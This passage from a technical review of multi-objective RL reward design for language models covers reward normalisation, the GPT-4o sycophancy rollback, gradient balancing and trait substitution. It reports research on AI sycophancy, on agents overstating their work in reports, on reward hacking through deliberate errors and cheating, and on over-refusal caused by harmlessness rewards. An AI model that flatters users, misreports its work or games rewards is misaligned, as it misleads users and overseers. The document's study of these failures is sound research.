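The usual method adds the rewards and then normalises the totals. The totals have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 2.25, so the first response, which is sycophantic, gets a normalised score of (3.5 − 0.75)/2.25 = 1.22, and training reinforces it more than any other.

In the last column, the scores are normalised before they are added. The preference scores become 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The sycophancy score changes from −1 for sycophantic responses and 0 for the others to −1 and +1 respectively. Adding half the normalised sycophancy score to the normalised preference score puts the second response narrowly ahead.

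In this group, normalising separately gives the same relative advantages as a raw penalty of 2.24 points. Suppose these four responses are the only possible ones and are equally likely at the start. By the exact solution in the first section, with β = 1, sycophancy then rises from 50% to 80% under the half-point penalty but falls to 41% under the 2.24-point penalty.

A developer who knew the scale of each reward could simply pick the larger weight. Separate normalisation makes that unnecessary, but it also changes the effective weight from group to group. For a nominal weight *w*, the equivalent raw penalty is

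$$w \times \frac{\sigma_{\text{preference}}}{\sigma_{\text{sycophancy}}}$$

where each σ is a standard deviation within the group. The sycophancy score has a standard deviation of 0.5 if half the responses are sycophantic and 0.24 if one in sixteen is. The same nominal weight thus penalises sycophancy about twice as heavily when it is rare.

Normalisation is awkward for rewards that need a particular weight. The smallest sufficient agreement penalty is measured in reward model points, and if a Brier term counts for more than correctness, a model can earn a higher reward by making deliberate errors. Normalisation also magnifies trivial differences, so four scores between 0.998 and 1 can end up spread as widely as four between −2 and 4.

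An auxiliary reward's weight can matter little when normalisation comes after weighting. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) used GRPO to train language model agents with an added reward for prediction at each step, and varied that reward's coefficient over a tenfold range. The largest advantages were about 7, 9 and 7, with no trend, and training collapsed every time.

### Tests of separate normalisation

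*GDPO*, from NVIDIA, is the main study of normalising rewards separately. Its method normalises each reward within the group of responses to a prompt, adds the weighted results, and normalises the sum over the whole batch of prompts so that advantages do not grow with the number of rewards. When every response to a prompt passes the correctness check, the last step also keeps a lightly weighted auxiliary reward small relative to the signals from other prompts.

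The paper's main argument is that adding the rewards before normalising them loses information. With two responses and two pass-or-fail rewards, if one response fails both tests, ordinary GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it passes one test or both. Normalising each reward separately makes the advantage for passing both twice as large as for passing one.

In another of the paper's examples, normalising each reward separately does not distinguish the responses, contrary to the paper's prediction. Three responses score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so their totals tie and ordinary GRPO gets no signal. After separate normalisation, the two rewards are exact opposites, so with equal weights they still cancel.

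The experiments are more persuasive. In the first, small Qwen models learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct formatting. With ordinary GRPO, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 30.2% accuracy and 76.3% correct formatting over five runs. With separate normalisation, it averaged 32.8% and 80.7%. A simpler change, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, produced a model that never got the format right.

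In mathematics, the two rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results for DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Separate normalisation | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary GRPO, length reward only for correct answers | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Separate normalisation, length reward only for correct answers | 57.7% | 12.3% |

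With either method, a smaller model learned to meet the limit within about 100 steps, and its accuracy dropped at first. Lowering the length reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit. Its answers became clearly longer only at a weight of 0.25. When one goal is much easier than another, a policy may optimize the easy one at almost any weight.

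Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. Accuracy rose, and changing the weight then had a steady effect on length. OpenAI's safe-completion reward, which multiplies helpfulness by safety, works similarly.

The third experiment, on programming, added a reward for code that runs without errors. Pass rates were about the same with both methods, but separate normalisation gave fewer overlong and fewer faulty programs.

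All of these rewards come from simple programs, so the study does not show what happens when a learned preference score is combined with a sycophancy or harm score. The same problem of scale arises there, but small differences in a reward model's scores may be mostly noise, which normalisation would amplify. *Decomposer* (2026), on turning symbolic music into programs, also adopts NVIDIA's method because a high-variance reward can override the intended weights. *CorrGRPO* (2026) instead normalises rewards using the correlations between them. It can be combined with NVIDIA's method, but the paper does not claim that this always helps.

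### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

A new reward can also weaken the restraint an existing one provides, as seems to have happened with the GPT-4o update mentioned in the first section.

OpenAI says it develops many small changes to ChatGPT's models separately, tests each one, and merges them into a single update. Reinforcement learning then uses several reward signals at once, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes to the use of user feedback, memory and newer data, including the reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

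OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. On Monday it began a full return to the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's "early assessment", published on May 2, was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the primary reward signal. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward based on them probably contributed. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

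Testing each change separately could miss such a problem. Suppose, for example, that the primary reward scores a correction one point above an agreeing answer, and each of three changes shifts this difference by 0.4 points in favour of agreement. If the starting policy agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time and β = 0.2, training without any of the changes reduces this to 0.2%. With one change the rate is 1%, so a test of any single change would find almost no sycophancy, but it rises to 8% with two changes and 40% with all three.

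OpenAI's pre-release checks were also poorly suited to catching this failure. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive user data. It has since said it will add such a test, treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, and let some users opt in to early trials.

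OpenAI reports no controlled test of its diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right, the added reward caused damage that the main reward had been preventing. This reverses the usual case, in which an auxiliary reward is added to correct a problem caused by the preference reward.

### Pareto frontiers and weight sweeps

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier consists of the policies that no other available policy dominates. Along the frontier, a developer can improve on one goal only by doing worse on another.

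To trace the frontier, researchers train a policy at each of several weights and plot the scores. The plot shows how much harmlessness the policy loses for each gain in helpfulness. It also helps researchers avoid mistaking a different point on the same curve for a safer method, a common error when methods are compared at a single weight. The developer still has to choose a point on the curve.

A weighted sum of rewards can miss some policies on the Pareto frontier. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for helpfulness and harmlessness, so that none dominates another. If the weights add up to one, the third policy always totals 0.4, while the first or the second totals at least 0.5, so no weighting selects the third. A language model could in theory do better than the third policy by behaving like each of the first two half the time, which averages 0.5 on both goals,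 but few developers would want this because half the answers would be useless and the other half harmful.

Maximising an average of rewards can also lead to a bland compromise. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which responses *y* lie between 0 and 1 and the two rewards are 1 − *y*² and 1 − (1 − *y*)². With equal weights, the best policy always answers 0.5 and earns 0.75 on each reward. If users will draw several responses and keep the one they like best, a policy that covers both ends of the range serves them better. The paper's method trains policies for this kind of use.

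Takakura and colleagues then varied the weight between helpfulness and harmlessness on a seven-billion-parameter model. They held the KL divergence from the starting policy near 0.1 in every run, because more optimization alone can make a policy look better. They evaluated the results with a larger reward model than the one used in training. Their method achieved a better frontier between helpfulness and harmlessness than ordinary weighted training when they used best-of-4 sampling, but not without it. The frontier therefore depends on how a product's responses are selected as well as on how the policy was trained.

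### Balancing gradients

A developer can compute a gradient for each goal and combine the gradients instead of adding the reward scores. A gradient is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises a reward fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. If that vector is zero, no small step improves every goal. Otherwise, a small enough step in its direction improves them all.

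*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that MGDA improves all goals at the same rate, so a goal that is already nearly satisfied slows progress on the rest. Their method, GAPO, first divides each gradient by its length or, in a variant, by its length squared.

Suppose the gradients for two goals are at right angles, with lengths of 10 and 1. Following their sum improves the first goal 100 times as much as the second. MGDA improves both equally, and GAPO improves the first ten times as much. With two goals, GAPO always scales the gradients to equal length and averages them, so it does for gradients roughly what separate normalisation does for rewards.

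Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. They used only the last layer's gradients, because storing full gradients for every goal takes too much memory.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
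| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

On these scores, GAPO dominates both Safe RLHF and MGDA, but not the single-goal policies. Each of those is far better on its own goal, although the one trained only for harmlessness refuses most prompts. Safe RLHF barely improved harmlessness here, probably because the starting policy was already close to the harm limit and the multiplier on harm fell quickly. A stricter limit might have worked better.

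The reward and cost models used in training also produced the scores in the table, so some of the gains may be over-optimization. As a partial check, GPT-4o compared the trained policies' answers with the starting policy's on 129 ordinary requests and 83 adversarial ones, and GAPO again did better than Safe RLHF.

The team also tested helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A version of GAPO that accepts weights usually beat ordinary weighted rewards at the two middle settings and did slightly worse at the two extremes. Balancing gradients therefore seems to help when both goals matter about equally, but four settings on one model are weak evidence for a better trade-off frontier.

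### When one goal improves at another's expense

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested nine ways of combining rewards, including fixed weights, adaptive weights, a moving multiplier and MGDA. They count a goal as suffering interference if, while another goal improves, its score falls below its peak by more than both the usual noise and 15% of the range of its scores.

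In the main experiment, three small models solved mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. Lu and Jiang tested ten methods, including one of their own, and found interference in 19 of 30 runs. Accuracy was the goal that declined in all 19, and 18 of them used one of two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, nearly every method improved all three goals. The pattern was similar under GRPO, with interference in 21 of 30 runs.

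Competition between the goals caused most of the loss. Qwen2.5-1.5B finished at 53.5% accuracy when trained on accuracy alone and at 35.9% when trained on all three rewards with equal weights. With all three rewards, its answers averaged 113 tokens instead of 505. On another task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four and covered far less of the reference summary.

Accuracy fell even though the gradients of the different goals rarely pointed in opposite directions, so a lack of visible gradient conflict does not mean that goals are safe to combine. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, MGDA's accuracy fell 42 percentage points from its peak, the largest fall of any method. MGDA's guarantee of joint improvement assumes exact gradients and very small steps. Lu and Jiang did not test GAPO.

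#### A covariance test

They explain the effect with a more general version of the covariance result for sycophancy. For a small training step of size η, the change in goal *m* is approximately

$$\Delta r_m \approx \eta\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s), \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, s) = \sum_j w_j\, \mathrm{Cov}(r_m, r_j)$$

where *s* is the weighted total and the covariance is over responses to the same prompt. A goal improves if responses with a high total also tend to do well on that goal. If it is negatively correlated with a heavily weighted goal, its own weight may not be enough to keep the covariance positive.

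Like the mean reward gap, the law describes only the next small step. In the worked group of four responses, preference score and sycophancy are uncorrelated, so the half-point penalty makes the covariance slightly favourable. Sycophancy therefore falls at first, but stronger optimization raises it to 80%. The experiments show the same limitation, since the covariance for accuracy in mathematics was positive on average even in runs where accuracy fell from its peak.

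Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises a goal's weight whenever its average covariance falls below a target. With the highest target, COVER increased final accuracy in mathematics from 35.8% to 43.5%, and accuracy fell 10.1 points from its peak instead of 14.9. The covariance never reached that target, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step, up to 74% of the total. Much of the gain could have come simply from giving accuracy more weight. COVER did not prevent the collapse in summarisation.

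#### What the rewards measured

The rewards in this study are crude proxies, mostly simple rules. In one experiment, "helpfulness" is the number of words divided by 150, capped at 1. A response counts as concise if it is shorter than the average training response so far, so the target keeps falling as responses get shorter. Some of the interference may come from this moving target rather than from a general problem with combining rewards.

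The harmlessness test is even less informative. Its score came from a toxicity classifier, which detects abusive language, so dangerous instructions can pass if they are politely worded. The average score was 0.999 both before and after training. The lack of interference on this test is therefore not evidence about whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

COVER nevertheless raised the harmlessness weight at every step, until it made up about 70% of the total. A score that hardly varies has almost no covariance with anything, so the method could not distinguish a goal that had been met from one that had been neglected.

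### Keeping rewards apart

Some designs keep the rewards separate. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained models to write a confession after the main answer, with a reward for honesty that does not depend on how well the model did the task. The confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour.

Suppose a model cheats on a programming task, and the grader deducts *g* points if the model admits it. Adding an honesty reward of *w* to the same total makes confessing worthwhile only if *w* is greater than *g*. If the task grader is not given the confession, any positive *w* is enough. PPO-C hides the confidence statement from the reward model for the same reason.

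Separating the rewards also keeps the auxiliary reward from distorting the answer. With Ma and colleagues' separate token rewards, a wrong answer gets no reward for being easy to predict, so a large calibration weight no longer encourages deliberate errors.

The model may still perform worse, because both rewards change the same parameters. *Split Personality Training* puts the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of added weights. The adapter is switched off while the main model writes its answer, so training it cannot change the answer.

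A separate reward still needs a good definition. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends scoring an agent's report of its work separately from the work itself. In one case, an agent reported adding tooltips in seven places, including a chart button, but for that button it had only imported the tooltip code. The paper proposes testing a reporting score on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one excessively hedged. The task score should be the same for all three, and the reporting score should favour the faithful one. A score that penalised only false claims would reward leaving things out. Nobody has yet tested whether training on such a reporting score makes reports more faithful without slowing the work.

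Confessions and confidence estimates are separate from the answer, so they can have their own rewards, but sycophancy and harmfulness are properties of the answer, so the preference reward and the penalty have to act on the same words. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, try to keep the rewards apart even in this case. They argue that NVIDIA's method still merges the rewards before each update, so conflicting goals continue to compete.

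PRISM trains one policy for each reward and another that learns to produce responses that fail on any of them. To choose each word, it adds the reward policies' weighted scores for each possible next word and subtracts the failure policy's. The policies share one model and differ mainly in a short learned prefix. A developer can change the weights on these scores without retraining, but the computation grows with the number of rewards.

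According to PRISM's derivation, combining policies that are each optimal for one reward gives the policy that is optimal for a weighted sum of the rewards, minus a penalty for failures. PRISM therefore still trades the rewards off against each other, and any advantage has to come from easier training.

On science questions, with rewards for accuracy and format, the paper reports that PRISM beat the best alternative by 17.8, 8.0 and 0.6 points for three small models. Most of the 17.8-point lead came from format. The 8.0-point lead seems to result from an arithmetic error, because averaging that model's scores the same way as the others' gives a lead of about 2.6 points. The paper also reports that PRISM ranked first among reinforcement learning methods on helpfulness and safety.

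## Effects of one correction on other traits

Traits such as length, confidence and agreement tend to occur together in a model's responses, so a correction to one can change the others. Lamparth and colleagues call one form of this reward bias substitution. A developer edits a reward to depend less on one unwanted trait, but the policy trained on the edited reward relies on another, correlated trait instead, without getting better at what the developer wanted.

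To see whether correcting one trait has affected others, one can compare two policies trained from the same starting point with the same β, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. The outcome depends on whether any other unwanted trait shifted and on how true quality, the average of what the developer wants, changed.

| | True quality rises | True quality stays the same | True quality falls |
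|---|---|---|---|
| No other unwanted trait shifts | Success | No effect | Overcorrection |
| Another unwanted trait shifts | Contaminated success | Neutral substitution | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the correction was too large, or because the trait carried useful information, as agreement does when the user is right. Lamparth and colleagues suggest training with partial corrections to tell the two causes apart. If half the correction gives better results than no correction, the full correction was too large.

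Substitution comes from editing the reward and can appear under moderate optimization, whereas ordinary over-optimization happens with a fixed reward. In the interference described in the previous section, the goal that is harmed has its own term in the reward, but the trait that grows under substitution is usually one that nobody intended to reward.

### How pressure moves between correlated traits

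Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a response's length, confidence and accuracy, but the developer wants only accuracy. In the starting policy's responses, each trait is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Longer responses contain more hedges, so length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. Longer responses are also slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.25. Confidence and accuracy are uncorrelated.

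When the traits are normal and the reward is a weighted sum of them, the exact solution from the first section moves the averages and leaves the spread alone:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\phi_j] = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \mathrm{Cov}(\phi_j, \phi_k)\, c_k$$

Here φ_j is a trait and c_k is the coefficient of trait *k* in the reward. This is the covariance rule from the previous section, except that when the traits are normally distributed it holds exactly at any strength of optimization.

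With β = 1, training on the original reward gives an average length of 0.75, an average confidence of 0.5 and an average accuracy of 1.25. If the developer removes length from the reward, average length falls to −0.25, as intended, but average confidence doubles to 1.0 and average accuracy drops to 1.0.

The coefficient on confidence was 1 in both cases. Longer responses contain more hedges, so rewarding length indirectly held confidence down. Removing that reward lets the existing preference for confidence take full effect. In general, removing a coefficient *a* on length changes confidence by −ρ*a*/β, where ρ is the correlation between length and confidence. A larger β shrinks this change but cannot reverse it, so training less hard is only a partial remedy.

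Because real reward models are not simple sums, Lamparth and colleagues added a squared term to the example. Their simulations reproduced all the outcomes in the table above. In that version, the correction also depends on which responses the developer uses to estimate the bias. With the same reward and starting policy, one set of responses gave an estimated coefficient of 1.0 and another gave −1.4. Subtracting the first estimate lowered true quality, and subtracting the second raised it.

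### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

In their main experiment, Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution in actual preference training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2, an eight-billion-parameter reward model. They applied the length penalty described in the first section, with λ at 0, 4 or 8, and ran each setting for 600 steps with each of four random seeds.

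| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended trivia | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, and sycophancy, measured by how often the model flipped its answers, did not change by a statistically significant amount.

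In the control runs, which had no penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the levels of the untrained model, so the damage came from the penalty rather than from preference training alone. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked.

The cause of the damage is less clear. Confidence rose by only four points while trivia accuracy fell by 15, so most of the added overconfidence comes from the model giving more wrong answers with about the same confidence as before. The correlated-traits explanation fits, since hedges take up space and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower. But shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact, which would lower accuracy even if the reward model did not favor confident answers. Repeating the experiment with a reward model corrected to not penalize hedging would help separate the two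 explanations.

The penalty may also have strengthened an existing bias against long answers. The team chose λ in advance and did not match it to the reward model's measured bias. Fein and colleagues had found that some recent reward models already score shorter answers higher, which Lamparth and colleagues attribute to how developers, including Skywork's, balanced their training data for length.

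This experiment shows, in one small model with one reward model, that adding a penalty on one trait to a preference reward can unintentionally damage calibration. The experiment penalised length, so it is not evidence about how a sycophancy penalty affects confidence.

### Length and sycophancy

Whether a sycophancy penalty has similar effects depends partly on which other traits sycophancy correlates with. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt (95% confidence interval 109 to 140).

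That is roughly 25 to 30 tokens. At λ = 4, a length penalty would favor the response that takes the poster's side by about one point, which is as large as the bias that doubled agreement from 20% to 40% in the first section's worked example. A sycophancy penalty could likewise make responses longer, because disagreeing usually takes some explanation.

One explanation for why sycophancy did not rise in the length-penalty experiment is that the two studies measured different things. Flipping a factual answer takes no more words than keeping it, but telling people tactfully that they were wrong takes quite a few. The Reddit data fit this explanation. When the team asked the models separately for a yes-or-no verdict on the poster, the verdicts had no reliable association with length. The length-penalty experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest change.

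### Why tests on fixed responses miss the problem

Developers usually test a reward model on a fixed set of responses, for example by checking how often it ranks a good answer above a bad one. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish success from substitution or overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every response.

The proof holds the test responses, the reward and the correction fixed and varies only the starting policy. The table adapts the proof to the three traits above, with β = 1 and length removed from the reward. The traits are uncorrelated in the test responses.

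| Correlation of length with confidence, in the starting policy | Correlation of length with accuracy, in the starting policy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every score computed on the test responses is the same in all four rows, because neither the responses nor the reward changes. The original proof uses a positive correlation between length and confidence, so confidence falls in its versions of the middle two rows. The formal definition of "substitution" is broader than the word suggests, because it includes any shift in another unwanted trait, even a decrease.

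The theorem shows that such starting policies exist, but not how common they are. It also requires that the test responses come from a source other than the starting policy. A developer who samples responses from the starting policy and knows β can weight each one by the exponential of its reward to estimate the effect of training. In what is often the most important case, when the trained policy favours responses that the starting policy almost never produces, this estimate becomes unreliable.

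There is some practical evidence of the same problem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which the reward model that scored best on RewardBench, a standard test, produced the weakest policy when used with PPO. They also re-tested a published length correction that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the average absolute correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models.

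This apparent success rests on a figure that pools responses to different prompts, whereas training and best-of-*N* compare responses to the same prompt. Among responses to the same prompt, the four most capable reward models all favoured shorter ones after the correction, and for three of them the correlation with length was stronger than before. On grade-school mathematics, all five reward models favoured longer responses, and best-of-*N* accuracy fell by 3.6 points with one of them.

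#### Testing the trained policy

A matching theorem shows that testers can always tell the outcomes apart if they also measure responses from the policies trained with and without the correction. The proof is short because changes in those policies define the outcomes.

Testing whether correcting one trait changes others is hard in practice, because testers need a list of traits that might shift and a measure of quality that does not share the reward's biases. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers run best-of-*N* or a short training run from at least two different starting policies, and report length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness each time. A clean result rules out substitution only among the traits on the list.

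#### What published corrections have measured

By this standard, the existing literature has large gaps. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training, most of them aimed at length:

- Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting. Two of these declines appeared only in the new re-tests, and one of those two methods, from Fein and colleagues, still improved quality with four of five reward models.
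- Twelve tested the resulting policy and reported better quality, but did not track enough other traits to rule out substitution.
- Thirteen did not measure the quality of the resulting policy.

None of the 30 measured the confidence of the resulting policy's responses, although a length penalty can be expected to affect it. The survey mostly documents missing evidence. Many of the 25 methods in the last two groups may have worked as intended, but their evaluations could not have revealed a side effect like the one in the length-penalty experiment.

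### Whether sycophancy and calibration move together

Raters tend to prefer agreement and dislike hedging, so preference training could make a model both more sycophantic and more overconfident. Even if the two traits share this cause, correcting one would not necessarily correct the other, because a penalty on sycophancy leaves the reward for confident wording in place.

Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, deliberately trained Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic. The model received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging. After 750 steps of GRPO, Sahoo tested its calibration on 1,000 MMLU questions, using the probabilities it assigned to the four answer options.

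| Training | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 | 55.6% |
| Imitation of correct trivia answers | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 | 53.9% |
| Reward for agreeing with wrong answers | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 | 54.9% |

The increase of 0.006 over the untrained model is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.38). But the intervals are about 0.05 wide, so the test could have missed a moderate effect, and the result is not good evidence that the two traits are independent. "Collapse" in the title refers to where Sahoo thinks the trend might lead with more training.

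Even a clear increase would have been hard to interpret. The reward included a bonus of up to 0.5 for confident wording, which could worsen calibration even if sycophancy had no effect. The model was also hard to make sycophantic. Before training, it corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. Sahoo infers a policy change from a rise in the training loss, which is a poor substitute for measuring sycophancy directly.

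Sahoo then recalibrated all three models by fitting an adjustment to their answer probabilities on 200 of the questions. On the other 800, the sycophantic model's ECE fell to 0.042. Sahoo emphasises that this is still above the 0.037 of the model trained on correct answers, but it is also below the untrained model's 0.060, so the result does not show lasting damage.

The length-penalty experiment offers a little more information. Calibration got worse there while sycophancy did not measurably change, so the two can move separately.

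#### Rewards against sycophancy

Some sycophancy penalties could harm calibration directly. For example, Mohsin and colleagues' penalty on hedging can also penalise honest expressions of doubt. If the preference reward already favours direct wording, this penalty would push the policy further towards overconfidence, and a test of sycophancy alone would not detect the change.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) train against sycophancy with a reward that uses neither an answer key nor human preferences. The policy answers a true-or-false question several times while a user presses for a particular answer. With each answer, it also predicts what share of the answers will be "true". The reward, known as the Bayesian Truth Serum, has two parts. One is the logarithm of an answer's actual frequency divided by its predicted frequency,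 which favours answers that are more common than predicted. The other favours accurate predictions.

Suppose five of eight responses answer "true", three give in to the user and answer "false", and all eight predict an even split. The "true" responses earn ln(0.625/0.5) ≈ 0.22 from the first part of the reward, and the "false" ones earn ln(0.375/0.5) ≈ −0.29. The paper proves that, under its assumptions about how models form answers, a sycophantic answer earns less on average than an honest one when the group of responses is large.

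Training reduced how often the model changed its answer under pressure, from 23% to 4%, and raised its accuracy under pressure from 80% to 93%. However, a model trained this way could still fail to change its answer when it should, a risk named in the title of *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026).

The prediction part of this reward resembles a calibration reward, but it scores the policy's forecasts against the policy's own answers rather than the truth. A policy that always gives the same wrong answer should therefore predict that answer with near certainty. The headline results of Mytsyk and colleagues are encouraging because they show lower sycophancy with higher accuracy, but they do not show whether the policy is less confident when it is wrong.

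### Warmth and reliability

The evidence about warmth is better. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, collected 3,667 model responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style without changing its content. They then trained five models, from an eight-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten responses, without using a reward.

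The warm models made more mistakes on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, with error rates rising by 7.4 percentage points on average. Their error rate was 11 points higher than the original models' when the user stated a false belief, and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. Scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU.

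Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, so fine-tuning by itself did not cause the warm models' loss of accuracy. The warm models' responses were also 143 characters shorter on average, but controlling for length reduced the effect of warmth only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. A system prompt asking models to be warm had similar but weaker and less consistent effects.

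Part of the result may come from how the study defined warmth. The rewritten responses contained more "validating language" along with empathy and informality, and a model that learns to validate people's feelings may also validate their claims. But errors also rose on questions that contained no opinion or emotion, so the definition cannot fully explain the result.

Warmth training did not noticeably change how often models refused the openly harmful requests in AdvBench. AdvBench contains no harmless requests, so it could not detect a change in over-refusal, which harmlessness rewards are known to increase.

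#### Whether less sycophancy means less warmth

*FIGS* (2026) tests the opposite direction with system prompts instead of training. One prompt told four recent models to be factual and neutral, hold their positions under pressure and draw proportionate conclusions. Sycophancy fell sharply, but in 8% to 42% of cases the models failed to give validation that the user's situation warranted.

The researchers then wrote a prompt that kept the rules about holding a position but also asked the model to show proportionate warmth and acknowledge what the user had disclosed. With this prompt, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate was 24.9%, down from 64.4% with neither prompt, and GPT-6 Astra's was 8.2%, down from 27.4%. Each of the four models failed to give warranted validation in at most 2 of 110 cases, no more often than without a prompt.

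The warmer prompt did not remove the trade-off entirely. Gemini's sycophancy was another 17.5 points lower with the neutral prompt than with the warmer one, but its validation failures were 40.9 points higher. The comparison somewhat favours the warmer prompt, because that prompt instructed the models to do roughly what the validation test measures. Even so, most of the reduction in sycophancy came without a loss of warmth, which suggests that sycophancy and warmth are easier to separate than the fine-tuning results imply.

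A reward could make the same distinction by scoring false agreement and warranted empathy separately. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rewarding warmth and accuracy together or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists. Anthropic's broader grading of relationship advice resembles the first idea.

### Evidence by pair of traits

No published experiment seems to have added a sycophancy penalty to a learned preference reward and then measured calibration, refusals and warmth in the same policy. The closest evidence comes from other corrections, other training methods or the reverse intervention.

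| Intervention | What else moved | Strength of the evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on length, with a preference reward | Confidence rose, and accuracy on open-ended trivia fell | Good for one small model, with controls and four seeds per setting | Lamparth and colleagues |
| Penalty on length, with a preference reward | No significant change in sycophancy | Weak, from the same experiment and one kind of sycophancy | Lamparth and colleagues |
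| None, comparison of existing responses | Responses that sided with a poster at fault were shorter | Good evidence of a correlation in eight models, but none about training | Lamparth and colleagues |
| Reward for agreeing with wrong answers | ECE rose by 0.006, which was not significant | Weak, with a separate bonus for confident wording | Sahoo |
| Reward against sycophancy, without a preference reward | Accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93% | Moderate, on true-or-false questions | Mytsyk and colleagues |
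| Imitation of warm responses | Errors and sycophancy rose | Strong for imitation, with five models and a cold-style control | Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Imitation of warm responses | Refusals of harmful requests stayed about the same | Moderate, with no test of over-refusal | Ibrahim and colleagues |
| System prompt against sycophancy | Warranted validation fell with a neutral prompt but not with a warmer one | Moderate, with four models and no training | *FIGS* |
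| Reward for calibration, with a correctness check | Accuracy fell on some hard problems | Mixed, and later methods recovered much of the loss | Ma and colleagues; Lee and Lee |
| Reward for harmlessness, with a helpfulness reward | Refusals of harmless questions rose, to 70% in one case | Good, though the size varies greatly with the method | Liang and colleagues |
| Penalty on sycophancy, with a preference reward | Effects on calibration, refusals and warmth unknown | No direct evidence | None |
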